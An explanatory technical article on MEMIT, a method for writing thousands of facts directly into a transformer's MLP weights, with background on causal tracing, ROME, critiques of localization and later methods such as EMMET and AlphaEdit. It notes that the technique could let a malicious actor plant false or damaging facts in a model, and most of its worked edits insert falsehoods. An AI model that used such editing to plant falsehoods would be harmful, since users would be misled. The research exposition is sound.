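# MEMIT: editing thousands of facts in a language model's weights at once

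## Background: how a language model recalls a fact, and how one fact can be edited

MEMIT, short for "mass-editing memory in a transformer", is a method for changing facts that a language model has learned, thousands at a time, without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues showed how to calculate new values for some of those weights so that the model gives different answers about chosen subjects and, as far as possible, the same answers about everything else.

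The MEMIT paper uses Michael Jordan as its running example. A large model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". After the edit, it should complete the same words with "baseball". The same operation should also make thousands of other edits.

In practice, people would mostly use editing to insert true facts. On a companion web page, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues list errors in GPT-3: the model put the star Arneb in the constellation Aquila (it is in Lepus) and named Mike Pence as the current vice president after he had left office. Retraining a large model to fix such errors can cost too much. But false facts are better for testing an editing method, because a model is unlikely to have learned an answer like "baseball" from its training text. If the model gives that answer after the edit, the edit probably caused it.

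### Facts, layers and memories

In MEMIT, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. A list of edits may not contain two different objects for the same subject and relation, so it cannot change Jordan's sport to both baseball and soccer. Triples also have a direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two facts and need two edits. Much knowledge does not fit this format, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and how to carry out a procedure.

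The models in question are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues ran most of their MEMIT experiments, has 28. For each token the model keeps a vector, the hidden state, and every layer adds two further vectors to it:

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. The vector $a_t^{l}$ comes from attention, which draws on the hidden states of that token and the tokens before it. Attention is the only part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. The vector $m_t^{l}$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately:

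$$m_t^{l} = W_{out}^{l}\,\sigma\left(W_{in}^{l}\,\gamma(h_t^{l-1})\right)$$

The MLP normalizes the hidden state ($\gamma$), multiplies it by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function ($\sigma$) and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W_{out}$. ROME and MEMIT both edit this second matrix. Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the last hidden state is the sum of the token's starting vector and all of these outputs. The model computes its prediction from that sum at the final token. Changing one MLP therefore changes one term in the sum, along with any later layers' outputs that change as a result.

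How could a matrix hold a fact? The idea is older than language models. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors, a key $q$ and a datum $x$, by multiplying each pair into a matrix and adding all the matrices together: $M = \sum_p x_p q_p^T$. Multiplying $M$ by one of the keys gives back its datum, plus interference from the rest:

$$M q_r = x_r \lVert q_r \rVert^2 + \sum_{p \neq r} x_p \,(q_p^T q_r)$$

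If all keys are perpendicular to one another, the second term vanishes and recall is perfect up to scale. If they overlap, recalling one answer also brings back parts of others, an effect Kohonen called crosstalk. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at nearly the same scheme from biology, with two groups of neurons whose connections change in proportion to the activity at both ends. Anderson found that recall returns the stored pattern plus a calculable amount of noise from the other associations. When many facts share one matrix, writing a new one can therefore disturb the old ones, to a degree that depends on how much their keys overlap.

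*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) brought this view to transformers. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but until then researchers had studied them far less than the attention layers. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as one memory, with a key in the first matrix that responds to a pattern in the text and a value in the second that favors certain next words. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and one key, for example, responded to text about television shows.

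The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word of the example that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small share. Facts also don't map one-to-one onto neurons, since a typical input activated hundreds of these memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it.

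ROME and MEMIT use a different version of the idea, closer to Kohonen's. The key is the whole vector that enters $W_{out}$, and it encodes the subject. The value is the whole vector that comes out, and it encodes what the model recalls about that subject. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.) *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first MLP matrix detects that the two names occur together, and the second adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the hidden state. Attention then carries this information to the last word, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

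### Causal tracing

The method that suggested this sequence is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced some months before MEMIT. It measures how much each hidden state matters to a correct answer. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the right answer is "Seattle". The procedure runs the model three ways:

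1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, enough to hide which subject the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that state's indirect effect.

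Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the answer can be recovered.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. The map showed strong effects in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 lost percentage points on average. When the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately, the MLPs accounted for most of the effect at this earlier site (6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention). They had to restore ten layers' outputs at a time because restoring one layer's MLP output made almost no difference,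 so the information seems to build up over several layers.

This led to a three-stage picture of recall. Early attention layers gather the subject's name into the hidden state at the name's last token. MLP layers read that state and add what the model has stored about the subject. Later attention layers copy the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

Some prompts differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". In some prompts no subject token stood out. MEMIT nevertheless always uses the last subject token.

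Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, later tested this account with a different intervention, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to selected earlier tokens. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. They confirmed that early MLP layers load many attributes onto the last subject token, but also found that the attention heads that extract the answer often store subject-to-attribute mappings in their own weights. If so, part of what the model stores about a subject is in weights that neither ROME nor MEMIT changes.

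It is also unclear how far this account applies beyond GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the early-MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention mattered more in Qwen models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports partly conflicting results. It used causal tracing on four models, including Qwen and some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The main early site was in the MLPs in all four, with attention playing a secondary part in Qwen.

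Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) pose the broadest challenge to the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers, calling it simplistic and misleading in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give the right answer. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and about 80% had a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same job. They leave open whether models ever use this second set in normal operation.

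### ROME: editing one fact

Causal tracing identifies the hidden states that matter when a model recalls a fact, but it does not establish that the nearby weights store the fact. To test that, Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits a single MLP layer. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so editing one should be enough. Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

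In the first step, the researchers find the key $k_*$ by running the model on 50 short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", each with a different random opening, and averaging the vectors that enter $W_{out}$ at the last subject token.

The second step finds the value, still without changing any weights. An optimizer searches for a vector $v_*$ that, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes "Rome" the likely completion of a prompt about the tower's location. The optimizer also has to keep the model's completions of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes where the model places the tower but not what kind of thing it takes the tower to be.

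The third step writes the pair into the matrix. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that maps $k_*$ to exactly $v_*$ and otherwise keeps the squared error on the layer's existing keys and values as small as possible. This problem has a direct solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The term $v_* - W k_*$ is the difference between the desired output for this key and its current output. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ confirms that the new output is exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys already in use. No list of these keys exists, so the researchers estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The inverse of $C$ reduces the change along directions that ordinary keys use heavily, which limits the crosstalk Kohonen described.

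The edit also changed text unlike the original statement. On the ROME paper's companion web page, Meng, Bau and colleagues report that the edited model, given a prompt about sights near the Eiffel Tower, suggested places in Rome. They distinguish knowing a fact from repeating a sentence, and take this result as evidence of knowing. In another test, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. GPT-2 XL then wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, while its text about another physicist, Robert Millikan, still described work in astronomy and astrophysics.

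Running ROME a thousand times does not work as a way to edit a thousand facts. When Meng and colleagues tried repeated edits on GPT-J for the MEMIT paper, ROME did well up to 10 edits and declined from 32. This is probably because ROME's formula meets each new edit's constraint exactly, but $C$ is a fixed estimate from Wikipedia text, so nothing in the calculation protects earlier edits. The largest earlier test of other editors that Meng and colleagues cite covered 75 edits, with a system that left the original weights unchanged and sent edited facts through separate parameters. MEMIT gives up the exact constraint, solves for all the new facts together and divides the change among several layers.

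### What an edit has to achieve

Meng and colleagues judge an edit, such as changing Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, by four criteria. The most basic is efficacy, which means that the model now assigns a higher probability to "baseball" than to "basketball" when given the prompt used for the edit. Generalization means that the change survives rephrasing, so that "What sport does he play professionally?" also leads to baseball. Specificity means that facts about other people stay the same, so the model should still give basketball as the sport of Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. Fluency means that the model still produces natural text, so an output of "baseball baseball baseball" fails even though it contains the right word.

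Each of these four requirements is easy to meet alone, but meeting them all together is difficult. A model that answered "baseball" to every question about sport would score perfectly on the first two, and an unedited model would do very well on the last two. Meng and colleagues set out to meet all four for thousands of facts.

Most methods for changing a model adjust its weights by further training, without any account of what the weights do. MEMIT starts from a hypothesis about how recall works. The researchers hoped that understanding network internals better would lead to more transparent ways to "edit, control, and audit models". "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" also warns that the same methods might let a malicious actor insert false or damaging information absent from the training data. Most of the paper's own test edits were false statements of this kind.

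## Choosing which layers to edit

The first step in MEMIT is to choose which layers to edit. Researchers do this once for each model, then edit the same layers for every fact. Meng and colleagues reasoned that several MLPs could each supply part of a new memory, because all the MLPs add to the same hidden state. They used causal tracing to decide which MLPs to edit.

### How MEMIT chooses

Meng and colleagues first traced 501 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. The results looked much like those for GPT-2 XL, except that attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token. That attention might be retrieving the fact, or it might only be combining the tokens of the subject's name.

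To find out, they repeated the tracing with part of the network frozen. Normally, after a researcher restores the hidden state at layer 4, all the later layers at that token process it and add to it. In the repeat, the researchers held the MLP outputs at the last subject token at their values from the corrupted run, so those MLPs could not respond to the restoration. If restoring a state now recovers much less of the answer, the answer depends on what later MLPs do with that state. If it recovers about as much as before, the state already contained the information needed to produce the answer.

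Freezing the MLPs sharply reduced the effect of restoring early states, but the reduction was smaller after layer 8. Freezing attention hardly changed the results, which suggests that early attention only assembles the name. MEMIT edits the layers where freezing the MLPs reduced the effect most, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. In GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, it edits layers 6 to 10.

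Meng and colleagues then compared five sets of MLP layers, four in the region with strong tracing effects and one among the late layers. Editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Edits to the late MLPs did considerably worse, and so did edits to attention, whether early or late. They concluded that the causal analysis matters to MEMIT's performance.

The comparison supports the choice of region, but it is weaker evidence that tracing explains why the region works. Late layers could do badly simply because attention has to carry the new information from the subject to the end of the prompt, and few layers remain to do that after a late edit.

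### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the same place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. It numbers layers from 1, whereas the MEMIT paper numbers them from 0, so MEMIT's layers 3 to 8 become layers 4 to 9, and ROME's default layer in GPT-J becomes 6 instead of 5. In this numbering, tracing placed many facts outside MEMIT's range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

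They used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28), one layer at a time. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

Edit success is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back when five neighboring MLP layers are restored together.

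The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at ROME's default layer and close to zero at most other layers. A fact with a strong tracing effect at a given layer was therefore no easier to change there. In regressions that Hase and colleagues fitted to all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained only 94.8%.

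The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the contrast between layer 28 and the other eight, leaving little for tracing to explain. Rephrased prompts are a fairer test because layer choice explained only 27.9% of the variance there, but adding tracing raised this to just 30.3%. The researchers got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead. For 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added 0.2 points.

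Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four others, using ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The table gives the results for MEMIT, which they applied to five layers. The example fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer | With tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
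| Inserting an error | Make "Sweden" likely | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Reversing the trace | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 21.2% | 21.8% |
| Erasing | Make "Spain" unlikely | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Amplifying | Make "Spain" more likely | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise hides the subject | 34.5% | 35.4% |

Tracing added at most 3.2 points across all tasks and methods. That maximum came from fine-tuning five layers on the forcing task, which is the most similar to causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input and has the same correct answer as its target. These runs edited one fact at a time, so they did not test which layers are best for the thousands of simultaneous edits that MEMIT makes.

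### Why both results can hold

Meng and colleagues compared layers using tracing results averaged over facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether differences in tracing results between facts predict differences in how well edits work. Early-to-middle layers can be good places to edit nearly every fact even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. The average matters more in practice for MEMIT, because it writes all its facts into the same few layers. But Hase and colleagues' result undermines the usual explanation that editing those layers works because the model stored the facts there.

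Hase and colleagues still see some use in tracing, because it drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. They also found that the best layer to edit depends on the measure. Edits to later layers mostly did better at preserving the model's general description of a subject, contrary to the trend on their other measures.

They suggested that an edit can succeed in a layer that did not hold the fact because one edited layer can override what five or ten others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this hypothesis, and they pointed out a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters. Hochman and colleagues later found that most facts have a second set of layers able to recall them, which fits the hypothesis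 fairly well.

Hase and colleagues also argue that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing measures which hidden states carry information while the model runs, and editing experiments measure where changing the weights best alters the output. If they are right, a successful edit is not evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

### How an edit can work where no fact was stored

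Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a possible mechanism. The matrix $W_{out}$ shortens its input vector, from 3,072 numbers to 768 in GPT-2 Small, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that input have no effect on the output. The vectors for two subjects can still differ in those dimensions, and an intervention can use that difference.

Their toy network shows how. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and returns $x$ again:

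$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ normally carries the input through to the output. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies in the hidden vector's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ from a run with input 5. The hidden vector changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, although $h_3$ has not changed, because the intervention has opened a second pathway through $h_2$.

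A ROME edit can work in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits to GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction in the MLP's hidden vector. The interventions and the edits had very similar effects in layers 20 to 35, all beyond layer 15, where tracing had found a peak in the same model. The interventions relied heavily on dimensions that $W_{out}$ maps to zero. When that part of the direction was removed, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. So a ROME edit can succeed by connecting information that identifies the subject to an output the layer did not previously produce for it, even if the fact was not in the layer beforehand.

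They also tested a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They replaced an MLP's weights with random numbers, which contain nothing learned about the task, and could still find a direction in its activations that strongly changed the model's behavior.

The comparison with ROME measured rewrite scores and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, but it did not test generalization to related facts or include MEMIT. It also does not show whether layers 20 to 35 store facts.

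Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that such directions are ordinary features of how networks represent information, not illusions. They show that the removal test can reject a direction that everyone accepts as genuine. In the toy network, copying $h_3$ from the run with input 5 gives the correct output of 5. When they remove the part of that direction that the output weights map to zero, the output is only 1.8. A weaker effect after the removal is therefore poor evidence that a direction is spurious.

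Wu and colleagues also criticize a separate experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to swap the answers to two prompts and tested it on the same two prompts. Such a direction might just return the other prompt's answer. This criticism does not affect the comparison with ROME, which starts from finished edits, but the objection to the removal test does, because the 0.001 result depends on that test. Even if that objection is right, a successful edit would still not be evidence of where a fact is stored.

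If MEMIT makes GPT-J answer "baseball" when asked for Michael Jordan's sport, then the edited MLPs receive enough information to recognize Jordan, and later layers can use what those MLPs add. This shows where the model can take in a new association, but not where it stored "basketball". Evidence on that has to come from experiments on the unedited model, such as tracing or blocking attention, which also have limits.

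### Choosing layers by other means

If the layer matters and tracing is a poor guide for individual facts, one option is to try every layer for every fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) does this for three models and five datasets, using a revised version of ROME. It compares the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset, called the golden layer. On CounterFact, a standard set of false facts to insert, rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 98.7% with the golden layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, the difference was at most 0.05 percentage points. It was larger on WikiBio, a dataset with longer texts, where GPT-2 XL reached 82.6% with the golden layer and 89.0% with the best layer for each fact. The best layers differed between models but were fairly stable across datasets.

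So a fixed choice of layer costs little, at least for methods that edit one layer. To find a good one without trial edits, Datta and colleagues use gradients, which give the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on an answer. For each fact in a small sample, they compute the gradient for the old answer and the gradient for the new one, and they pick the layer where the two align most strongly:

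$$G^* = \arg\max_{L} \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(Q_i, K_i')$$

Here $\theta_L$ stands for the weights of layer $L$, $Q_i$ for the prompt, $K_i$ and $K_i'$ for the old and new answers, and $\ell$ for the error. On GPT-2 XL, this method was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. The layers it selected scored on average only about 2% higher overall than those selected by tracing. Tracing did better than picking layers at random, so averaged tracing results are of some use in choosing where to edit. The main experiments did not include MEMIT, which needs a range of layers.

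*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests MEMIT in models that fill in blanks. The researchers wrote 500 facts at a time and varied the token and the layers they edited. Edits worked best at the last subject token, as in GPT-style models, and in early-to-middle layers. The best layers overlapped with those that tracing had highlighted but did not match exactly, so the researchers chose the layers for each model by measuring edit success.

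Editing well-chosen layers was not enough for longer answers. In LLaDA, one of these models, efficacy fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers, while in Llama 3, a conventional model of similar size, it fell only from 98% to 89%. LLaDA's efficacy fell so far because the researchers had optimized the edit with every answer position blank, but the model fills in a long answer step by step, so some positions are already filled when it predicts the rest. For answers that the model had predicted correctly from blanks alone, revealing one correct token caused it to get some of the others wrong in 33% to 53% of cases. Editing the same layers but including partly filled answers in the optimization raised LLaDA's efficacy on four-token answers to 73%.

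## Calculating the edits and writing them into the weights

Once the layers are chosen, MEMIT calculates new weights in two stages. The first stage takes each fact separately and finds a hidden state that makes the model give the new answer. The second stage changes the MLP matrices so that the model produces all of these hidden states, or close approximations, by itself.

### A target for each fact

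In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. To make Michael Jordan a baseball player, Meng and colleagues run the unedited model on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and add a vector $\delta$ to the hidden state of "Jordan" after layer 8. Gradient descent then adjusts $\delta$, with all weights fixed, to make "baseball" as likely as possible:

$$z = h^{L} + \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \mathbb{P}_{h^{L}+\delta}\left[\,o \mid x_j \oplus p\,\right]$$

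Here $L$ is the last edited layer, $h^L$ the original hidden state at that layer, $p$ the prompt and $o$ the new object. Each $x_j$ is random text placed before the prompt. Averaging over $P$ of them makes it less likely that $\delta$ works only for the bare prompt. The result, $z$, is the target for this fact.

In GPT-J the optimizer takes 25 steps, and $\delta$ may be at most three quarters as long as the original hidden state. ROME searches for a value in a similar way, but it targets the output of one MLP, while MEMIT targets a hidden state that six MLPs build up together.

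### Writing many facts into one layer

Suppose for now that a single layer has to store all the new facts. Let the columns of $K$ be their keys and the columns of $M$ the outputs that the layer should give for them. $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the keys and outputs of the memories already in the layer. ROME required the new output to be exact. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new memories:

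$$W_1 = \arg\min_{W} \left( \lVert W K_0 - M_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert W K - M \rVert^2 \right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W_1\,(K_0K_0^T + KK^T) = M_0K_0^T + MK^T$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training left the original matrix $W_0$ as the best fit to the old memories alone, so that $W_0K_0K_0^T = M_0K_0^T$. (The assumption does little harm. If the old outputs are simply whatever $W_0$ now gives for the old keys, it holds automatically.) Writing $W_1 = W_0 + \Delta$ and subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

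$$\Delta = R K^T (C_0 + K K^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M - W_0K, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^T$$

$R$ contains the differences between the desired outputs and the current ones. The product $RK^T$ is Kohonen's old method, which multiplies each difference by its key and adds up the results. The inverse corrects for overlap among the new keys and between the new keys and the old ones.

The formula no longer contains the old outputs, and the old keys appear only in $C_0$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, as in ROME. They run GPT-J on 100,000 samples, average $kk^T$ over the keys that occur, and multiply the average by a number $\lambda$. Memories whose keys rarely come up in Wikipedia text therefore get less protection.

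Since $C_0$ is a sum over all old keys and the sample gives an average per key, $\lambda$ acts as the number of old memories. Meng and colleagues set it to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX. In their tests, raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and generalization. The combined score was highest when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

A layer with two inputs and one output shows how the formula behaves. Let $W_0 = [1, 0]$, and let the two new facts have keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and wanted outputs 5 and 3. The current outputs are 1 and 0, so the gaps are 4 and 3. Suppose that old memories use the first direction three times as heavily as the second:

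$$C_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = [4, 3]\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = [1, 1.5]$$

The outputs become 2 and 1.5. The edit closes a quarter of the gap for the first fact and half for the second, because changing the weights in the first direction would disturb more of what the layer already stores. Doubling $\lambda$ turns $C_0$ into $\mathrm{diag}(6, 2)$, and the outputs reach only 1.57 and 1.

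### Spreading the change over several layers

A single layer therefore tends to fall short of its targets. MEMIT works upward through the edited layers, and at each layer $l$ it requests an equal share of whatever gap remains:

$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 to close a fifth of what is then left, and so on up to layer 8, which has to close the rest. After updating each layer, MEMIT runs the model again, because the update changes the keys in the layers above and the hidden state at layer 8. Meng and colleagues spread the edit this way because earlier work had linked smaller weight changes to greater robustness.

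The table tracks a gap of 12, assuming for simplicity that each layer produces half of the change MEMIT assigns to it and that the layers above pass that change on unaltered.

| Layer | Gap before the update | Requested | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 8.66 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 7.22 | 3.61 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 5.41 | 5.41 | 2.71 |

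A gap of 2.71 remains. With a fixed request of 2 per layer, the remaining gap would be 6, so remeasuring it at each layer cuts the final error by more than half. But the layers no longer share the change equally, and the last layer changes most because it makes up for the shortfall from the others.

For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT took 6.54 hours to find the targets and 0.90 hours to do everything else, which was mostly inverting a large matrix. ROME took 12.29 hours for the same list, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer took about half an hour. Meng and colleagues computed the targets one at a time, but no target depends on another, so many could be computed in parallel. ROME's edits can't be, because each one starts from the weights that the previous edit produced.

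MEMIT differs from ROME both in accepting approximate outputs and in using several layers. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, tested the two changes separately. They derived a version of ROME, called EMMET, that writes a whole batch at once and requires every new output to be exact:

$$\Delta = R\,(K^T C_0^{-1} K)^{-1} K^T C_0^{-1}$$

With one fact, this is ROME's formula. EMMET handled batches of up to 10,000 edits and performed almost the same as MEMIT, and it damaged Llama 2 7B's performance on other language tasks by a similar amount. Exactness therefore seems to matter little. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because a key is itself an approximation, an average over random contexts, so matching it perfectly gains little. EMMET also isn't quite exact in practice, because they add a small constant to the diagonal of $K^T C_0^{-1} K$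 to keep its inverse stable.

Spreading the edits across several layers mattered more, but only for large batches. Editing a single layer worked for up to 4,096 facts in GPT-J, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama 2 7B. Above those limits, using several layers helped in the two GPT models but not in Llama.

### Adding edits later

The derivation assumes that all the edits are available at once. In practice facts keep changing, so an edited model will need more edits later. The simplest approach is to run MEMIT again on the edited model with the same $C_0$, but this doesn't protect the earlier edits. ROME has the same problem.

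Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this in its most demanding form, editing one fact at a time. As MEMIT edits to GPT-J accumulated, the model slowly forgot earlier ones, and facts about other subjects began to change. After about 1,400 edits the model collapsed, forgetting most earlier edits, and new ones stopped working. The edited layers had moved steadily further from their original weights until then, when the distance began to spike. Gupta and colleagues infer that these layers had become incompatible with the rest of the network.

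The model collapsed sooner with ROME, after 100 to 1,000 edits, because some individual facts broke it even as the first edit. No single fact did this with MEMIT, so the collapse there came from the accumulation of edits.

### AlphaEdit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, changed the formula in two ways. They restrict each update to directions that the old keys do not use, and they add the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$, to the memories that need protection:

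$$\Delta = R K^T P\,(K_pK_p^TP + KK^TP + I)^{-1}$$

The matrix $P$ removes every direction in which the old keys have a nonzero component, so $\Delta K_0 = 0$ and the layer's output for those keys cannot change. If the small example above had $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(3, 0)$, AlphaEdit would leave the first output at 1, however large the gap, and change only the second. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that MEMIT's formula approaches AlphaEdit's, apart from a stabilizing term, as the weight on old memories grows without limit.

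After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact was 98.9%, against 65.7% for MEMIT. MEMIT still reached 98.6% in GPT-J, which seems to be easier to edit. AlphaEdit's guarantee that old knowledge stays intact is limited, and specificity in Llama 3 fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. The proof covers only keys in the Wikipedia sample, and only approximately. Almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how heavily the sampled keys use it, is 0.01 or less.

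Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity on the original models. When they continued past the 3,000 edits that Fang and colleagues had tested, performance declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage also varied across newer model families, which they attribute to differences in architecture.

### Matching the batch solution

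Liu and colleagues observe that MEMIT can write 10,000 facts in one batch without collapse but fails when the same facts arrive one by one. They compare three rules for adding edit $t$, with key $k_t$ and gap $r_t$. The last column of the table gives the total weight change after 100 edits in a minimal case where $C_0 = 1$ and every key and every gap is 1.

| Rule | Weights after edit $t$ | Fastest possible growth | Change after 100 edits |
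|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore earlier edits | $W_{t-1} + r_t k_t^T (C_0 + k_t k_t^T)^{-1}$ | Proportional to $t$ | 50 |
| Protect earlier edits | $W_{t-1} + r_t k_t^T (C_0 + \sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^T)^{-1}$ | Proportional to $\log t$ | About 4.2 |
| Reproduce the batch solution | $W_0 + \left(\sum_{i \le t} r_i k_i^T\right)(C_0 + \sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^T)^{-1}$ | Bounded by a constant | 0.99 |

Under the first rule, which is MEMIT run repeatedly, each edit adds $1/(1+1)$. Under the second, which AlphaEdit introduced, edit $t$ adds $1/(t+1)$, so the steps shrink but their sum keeps growing. The third rule divides the sum of all the gaps by the sum of all the weights, which gives $100/101$. It measures every gap in the original model and keeps two running totals instead of a list of past edits, so its memory use does not grow.

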